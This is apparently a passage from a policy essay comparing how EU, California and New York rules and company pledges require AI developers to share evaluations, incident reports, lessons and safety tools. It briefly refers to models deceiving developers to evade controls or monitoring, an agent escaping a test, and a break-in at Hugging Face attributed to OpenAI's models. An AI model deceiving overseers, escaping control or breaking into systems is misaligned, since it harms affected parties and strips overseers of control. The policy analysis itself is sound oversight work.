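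The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less also have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives New York's maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

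### Access for evaluators

To fulfil this duty, a developer would give independent testers access to a model before release, with its safeguards off, and enough time to study it properly. The testers' time is a private good, but their findings become a public good if the testers can publish them.

The EU code comes fairly close to this. Companies that sign it agree to bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially, and to give those evaluators computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

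A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. The search exception could matter a lot, because few groups can do this work. A developer that uses it still decides for itself whether the model is safe enough, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

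The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also covers testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This is much like the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel describe, but it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted.

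California requires less. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to use any. In September 2026 the governor signed a second law, SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of audits (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Developers that choose to hire one may pay it at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

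The organisations report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but don't have to report their findings. The best reason to hire one may be that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider that the system went through an audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Developers can properly limit access to a model for security reasons. Each extra copy could be stolen, so a developer can reasonably insist that testers use its own computers or a secure enclave. It can also ask them to keep trade secrets, such as how it trained the model, but these don't include bad test results.

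### Keeping tests out of training data

A developer would filter known tests out of its training data, avoid training on questions that evaluators send it, and disclose publicly if it found that any had entered the training data anyway. These steps protect both published question sets, which are common-pool resources, and held-out tests, which are club goods that become less useful with use.

Signatories of the EU code may not train their models on evaluators' questions, or on the models' answers, without the evaluators' permission. During pre-release evaluations, they also may not store or analyse this material without permission. Outsiders can't easily check whether developers keep these promises.

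The code does less to protect tests that are already online. It gives "respecting canary strings" as one example of good practice. A canary string is an unusual run of characters that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. This fails if somebody copies the questions to another website without the string.

SB 53 has no rule about safety tests in training data, but it does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly trained on a safety test and then publicized its score might therefore break the law. If the test had leaked into the training data by accident, publicizing the score would probably be lawful, because SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

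Developers should have a duty to take reasonable care to keep test questions out of their training data. A duty to exclude every question would be too strict, since people paraphrase questions and post them where no filter will catch them. Developers also have a legitimate interest in keeping their training data secret, so a regulator could give a developer a list of questions to search for and ask only how many it found.

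### Reporting incidents and near misses

When an event causes or nearly causes harm, a developer would promptly tell a regulator what happened, why, and what it has done about it. A confidential report is a club good shared by the developer and the regulator. Its value to anyone else depends on what the regulator does with it.

The EU code sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
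|---|---|
| **Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **Serious cybersecurity breach** | 5 days |
| **A death** | 10 days |
| **Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights** | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A cyberattack may have a shorter limit than a death because the attack can spread to other victims while the developer investigates.

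The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. The developer updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where relevant. MLex (2025) reports that the Commission has published a template for these reports. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident doesn't cover this duty, so developers have less help with borderline cases.

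In California, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which could give developers a reason to investigate slowly.

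California's short list of critical safety incidents matters more than its deadline. The list has four entries:

- somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
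- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these definitions can determine whether a developer must report an incident. It was a serious cybersecurity breach, so under the EU code OpenAI's first report would have been due by 26 July 2026, five days after the company announced that its models were responsible. A lawyer might argue that the code doesn't cover a model that OpenAI had never put on the market. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so California's law would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth entry describes.

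Neither set of rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the earlier warning signs. Under the EU code, developers must consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, but they don't have to report them separately. Near misses appear only as background in reports on serious incidents.

A duty to report every near miss would overwhelm regulators, because an agent may run into access restrictions thousands of times a day and give up each time. It would be enough for developers to report individually the cases where only luck or somebody else's defences prevented serious harm, and to send totals for the rest. They should remove users' names and passwords from all these reports but keep the cause of the failure.

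SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and their employer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

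The federal bill H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "misuse" and "failure mode", but McGregor notes that it begins with voluntary measures. If a stricter federal rule followed, SB 53 would allow California to accept compliance with that rule instead, even if the state no longer received the reports.

China has imposed reporting duties on AI developers since 2023, but they mainly concern illegal content. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba must remove such content, adjust their models where necessary, and report it to the authorities. Officials could therefore learn of a fraudulent video, but the rules might not cover an agent that escaped from a test without producing illegal content.

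### Publishing the lessons

After repairing a fault, a developer would publish a short account of what failed, why, and how others could check for the same problem. The account would be a public good. Of the six duties, this one would probably help a hospital or a small developer most, and it is the one the law does least to require.

Under the EU code, companies publish summaries of their safety policies and of their reports on each model, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish incident reports. The Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, so one developer's report doesn't automatically reach another.

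SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The law defines incidents narrowly, so the report may have very few to include. New York's new office will also issue yearly reports, according to Government Technology.

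These summaries are better than nothing, but a year-end total comes too late for a company that has the same fault in March. A regulator could instead publish each lesson once the developer has repaired the fault, or at a set deadline if it hasn't. The EU code's limit of 30 business days for delaying evaluators' findings would be a sensible starting point for that deadline.

Whoever publishes should also explain what is missing. SB 53 has a good rule for this, though it applies to developers' safety documents, not to incidents. A developer that blacks out part of a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

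The World Internet Conference report on 24 countries also lists sharing information about risks across borders among the clearest gaps. None of the rules in the EU, California or New York requires a regulator to warn developers in other countries about an incident.

### Sharing screening tools

As suggested earlier, a developer would publish its ordinary tools (public goods) and offer its most sensitive classifiers to vetted companies (club goods).

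None of these laws imposes any of these duties. The EU code's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's output and offering tools that help others reduce the risks from the company's models, but these are only suggestions. A developer can satisfy the code with an excellent filter that it never shares with anyone. In the code's introduction, signatories also recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but this does not commit them to anything specific.

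For now, it may be enough for developers to publish their classifiers' error rates without giving away the classifiers. A developer that had to give away every classifier would have less reason to build a good one, and attackers could study the copies. Publishing error rates reveals little to attackers, and it lets customers and other developers see which approaches work.

Privacy law also limits what developers can share. A company may want to warn its rivals about a customer who keeps asking for help with nerve agents. If it sends them the customer's name and conversations, several companies could end up suspecting an innocent toxicologist. The wording of a common attack doesn't identify anyone and is usually more useful to the recipients.

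### Paying towards upkeep

A developer would pay a regular share of the cost of maintaining common tests, incident records and tools, which are public goods.

New York comes closest to making developers pay for shared safety infrastructure. Large developers there will pay a "pro rata assessment" to cover the financial regulator's costs in running the disclosure system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The assessment pays for officials to receive and read developers' documents, but not for writing new test questions or repairing old ones.

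The EU code makes developers contribute in kind, by giving evaluators free access and properly funding incident reporting. It doesn't fund the AI Office, which won't learn much from incident reports unless it can afford staff who understand them. The experts who led the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and pointed out that the UK's institute had recruited staff from leading developers by paying well above normal government salaries.

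How much a developer owes under this duty should depend on its size, since the same flat fee could be trivial for Google and ruinous for a new company. Paying for a test also shouldn't let a developer choose its questions. The levy discussed earlier could meet both conditions.

### Can sharing break competition law?

Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or agree to hold back products. A developer that warns its rivals about an escaped agent does neither. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because such information is very technical and different from prices or business plans.

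Other safety agreements are riskier under antitrust law. If ten developers agreed that none would release a model until all ten had passed a new test, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a smaller rival could say the others were using safety to slow it down. A shared list of banned customers could amount to a boycott. Even an honest warning about a model's dangerous new ability can reveal to competitors what a developer is about to sell.

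Companies can avoid much of the risk under competition law by sending sensitive reports to a neutral body, which removes commercial details before passing on the rest, and by opening their standards to every developer. A joint delay would carry much less legal risk if a law required it, because the government, not the companies, would have made the decision. Competition law doesn't justify hiding an incident from a regulator, since a regulator isn't a competitor.

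### What companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. It covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to get into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute says details of how members use it are unclear. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI used it to warn the others before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agreement is a club good, so a developer outside the Forum gets nothing from it directly.

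The institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish regular reports on how criminals and governments had misused their models. These reports are useful public goods, but they are the easiest kind of incident report to publish because someone else is at fault.

In September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since named four groups and agreed terms that give Apollo a limited right to publish. These promises go further than SB 813, which doesn't require developers to admit outside evaluators, but a company could withdraw them more easily than it could ignore a law.

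On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed, but other developers would benefit only if somebody shared the findings with them.

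### An earlier blueprint

Many of these ideas appear in a scheme from 2024. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report three kinds of information:

- **Development and use:** how a company trains its models and what people do with them. Only governments would see this.
- **Risks and harms:** test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would see these.
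- **Safeguards:** what the company does to prevent harm, and where that has failed. The same three groups would see this.

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This would discourage free-riding by turning the reports into a club good. But a small company with little to report, or a hospital that only uses AI, could be shut out of lessons it needs. Governments would know which company each report came from, but rivals and experts might get a version without names.

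The scheme also separates commercial secrets from safety information, which should help with competition law, but the line between them isn't always clear. As Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, a new way of making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a product improvement.

Governments have adopted the parts that require developers to send them information. The EU, California and New York require incident reports and can enforce this with penalties or other powers. California's yearly summary is a weak version of reporting without names. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles the exchange between developers, but it is voluntary and leaves out the independent experts. An earlier American reporting rule, which the 2024 paper cites as a model, ended in January 2025 when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

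Two proposals to make developers more willing to take part have made little progress. One would have each developer pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as it took part in good faith. The other would legally protect what developers report. Signatories of the EU code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from using the report. California exempts reports from public records requests. Both measures give less protection than the 2024 scheme.

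The 2024 paper also warns that a company that must disclose its test results may test less. The EU sensibly addresses this by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and follow their own published safety policies, but gives them more freedom than the EU does over which tests to run.

### Duties, laws and pledges

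None of these laws requires developers to share screening tools, publish the lessons of their own incidents or pay for shared tests.

| Duty | EU Act and code | California and New York | Voluntary pledges | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give evaluators access** | Yes, in the code, with exceptions | California: disclose outsiders' role; audits optional | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; auditor under the White House accord | Evaluators and the AI Office; the public if evaluators publish |
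| **Keep tests out of training data** | Evaluators' tests: yes, in the code. Published tests: good practice only | No rule | None in these pledges | Nobody outside can easily check |
| **Report incidents** | Within 2 to 15 days | California: 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies. New York: 72 hours from 2027 | Frontier Model Forum agreement covers some | Regulators; Forum members for what they share |
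| **Report near misses** | Only as background to a serious incident | California: only some cases of deception | Forum agreement may cover some | Mostly the developer alone |
| **Publish the lessons** | Summaries of policies and model reports, not incidents | Yearly summaries by state offices | Companies' reports on misuse | The public, in part |
| **Share screening tools** | Suggested, not required | No rule | Some companies release free tools | Anyone, for the tools they release |
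| **Pay towards upkeep** | Free access for evaluators | New York: a share of the regulator's costs | Forum's AI Safety Fund | Not applicable |
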